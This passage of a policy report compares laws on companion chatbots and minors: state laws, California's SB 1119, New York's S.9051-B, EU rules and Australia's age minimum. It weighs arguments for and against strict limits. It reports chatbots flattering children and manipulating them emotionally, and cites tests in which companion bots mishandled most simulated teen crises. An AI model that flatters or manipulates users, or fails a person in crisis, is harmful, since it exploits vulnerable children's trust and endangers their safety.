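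All twelve state laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add protections for minors, which generally cover sexual content, emotional manipulation and tools for parents. According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut's law is the most different. It forbids a company to offer minors a chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, whereas the other states mostly require reasonable measures to prevent harm.

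California and New York have since gone further. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text of California's new law, which the governor signed on 10 September. The law requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from doing 14 things with a child. These include encouraging the child to cause others severe emotional harm or to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, claiming to have feelings, and using flattery "disproportionate to the context".

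Under the same law, a child can by default chat for only one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't use earlier conversations in later ones. Only a parent can change these settings, so a 17-year-old with no linked parent account has no way to change them. A parent can also cut off access for a child under 16.

Adam's Law replaces California's earlier rules for known minors, such as a reminder to take a break every three hours (Eichen and Leong, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but most of its new duties don't begin until July. Its text doesn't delay the removal of the old rules, so California appears to have neither set in force for six months.

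New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 chatbot features that companies may not provide to anyone under 18, or to a user whose age they haven't checked. The banned features include flattery or sycophancy, claiming a personal relationship with the user, expressing the chatbot's "personal opinions", and asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The governor signed the law on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

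Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age and distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove a user's content, and most platforms must also offer an appeal that software alone can't decide. This is close to the right to contest a decision that this report recommends, although it may not cover private chat in a game. The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code restricts features that nudge children to stay online longer. Since December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts.

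| Rule | Limits on the machine | Limits on the child |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the twelve state laws | Sexual content and emotional manipulation | Controls that parents can use, such as screen-time settings |
| California's SB 1119 | 14 behaviours, including excessive flattery | Time limits that only a parent can change |
| New York's new law | 12 features, including sycophancy and opinions | No time limits, but users must pass an age check to get the banned features |
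| EU AI Act | Exploiting vulnerability due to age | None in this provision |
| Australia's minimum age | None in this provision | No account on major social media before 16 |

The American laws only partly match the research on agreeable chatbots. California and New York both restrict flattery, but neither requires a companion chatbot to object when a child treats someone badly. A chatbot that answered every story with "I see" could comply with both states' laws without giving Hannah any feedback that depends on how she behaved.

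New York's wording could even discourage useful disagreement. "I think you were unfair to Joe" might count as a personal opinion, so a cautious company would have the chatbot say that name-calling can hurt people and then ask what Joe said. The chatbot also couldn't ask Hannah the next day whether she and Joe had made up, because New York bars it from using personal matters she mentioned in an earlier session. California does the same unless a parent turns memory on. These rules protect privacy and make attachment less likely, but they also make it harder for a companion to check that a child went back to her friend.

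### The cases for and against strict limits

The main argument for strict limits is that some children have come to serious harm while researchers are still studying the products. *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul cited Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT. Saha and colleagues cite tests in which companion chatbots responded inappropriately to nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises and directed users to help in only 10%. Parents can't supervise every conversation, and children can't be expected to recognise manipulation by a product designed to be liked. On this view, companies should have to show that a companion is safe before children use it.

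A California State Assembly analysis of AB 2023, a companion bill, reports that the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego thought the bill didn't go far enough. Common Sense Media praised New York's law as the strongest of its kind in the country, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

Opponents argue that broad rules can turn into bans. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, for this reason. In a message quoted by the California Legislature, he called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent", but argued that young people can't prepare for a world full of AI if the law keeps them from using it. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* similarly warned that an earlier version of New York's bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools. Businesses have an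 obvious interest in looser rules, but ABC News also quotes an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, who raised the problem of vague wording by asking where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

Saha and colleagues warn that abrupt restrictions may push young people towards other systems, which could have fewer safeguards. A ban would also deprive lonely children of whatever comfort a companion gives them. It would prevent restrictions from being loosened gradually, so a child couldn't practise with some protection still in place and might use an unrestricted companion for the first time at 18.

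Research on norms supports limits on flattery more strongly than it supports time limits. An agreeable chatbot affected adults within one short conversation, so a one-hour limit wouldn't prevent this effect. It could still leave children more time for their friends, if they spent the extra time that way.

Age checks let companies treat a seven-year-old differently from an adult, but adults have to pass them too. Some methods use a face scan or a government document. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the data afterwards. Software can also misjudge a child's age, as Roblox's check has done.

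California lets companies skip the age check if they give every user the protections for children. That would be a sensible way to handle flattery, since the evidence that flattery affects how people treat each other comes from adults. It would be much less popular for time limits, because adults who hadn't proved their age would also have to stop after two hours a day.
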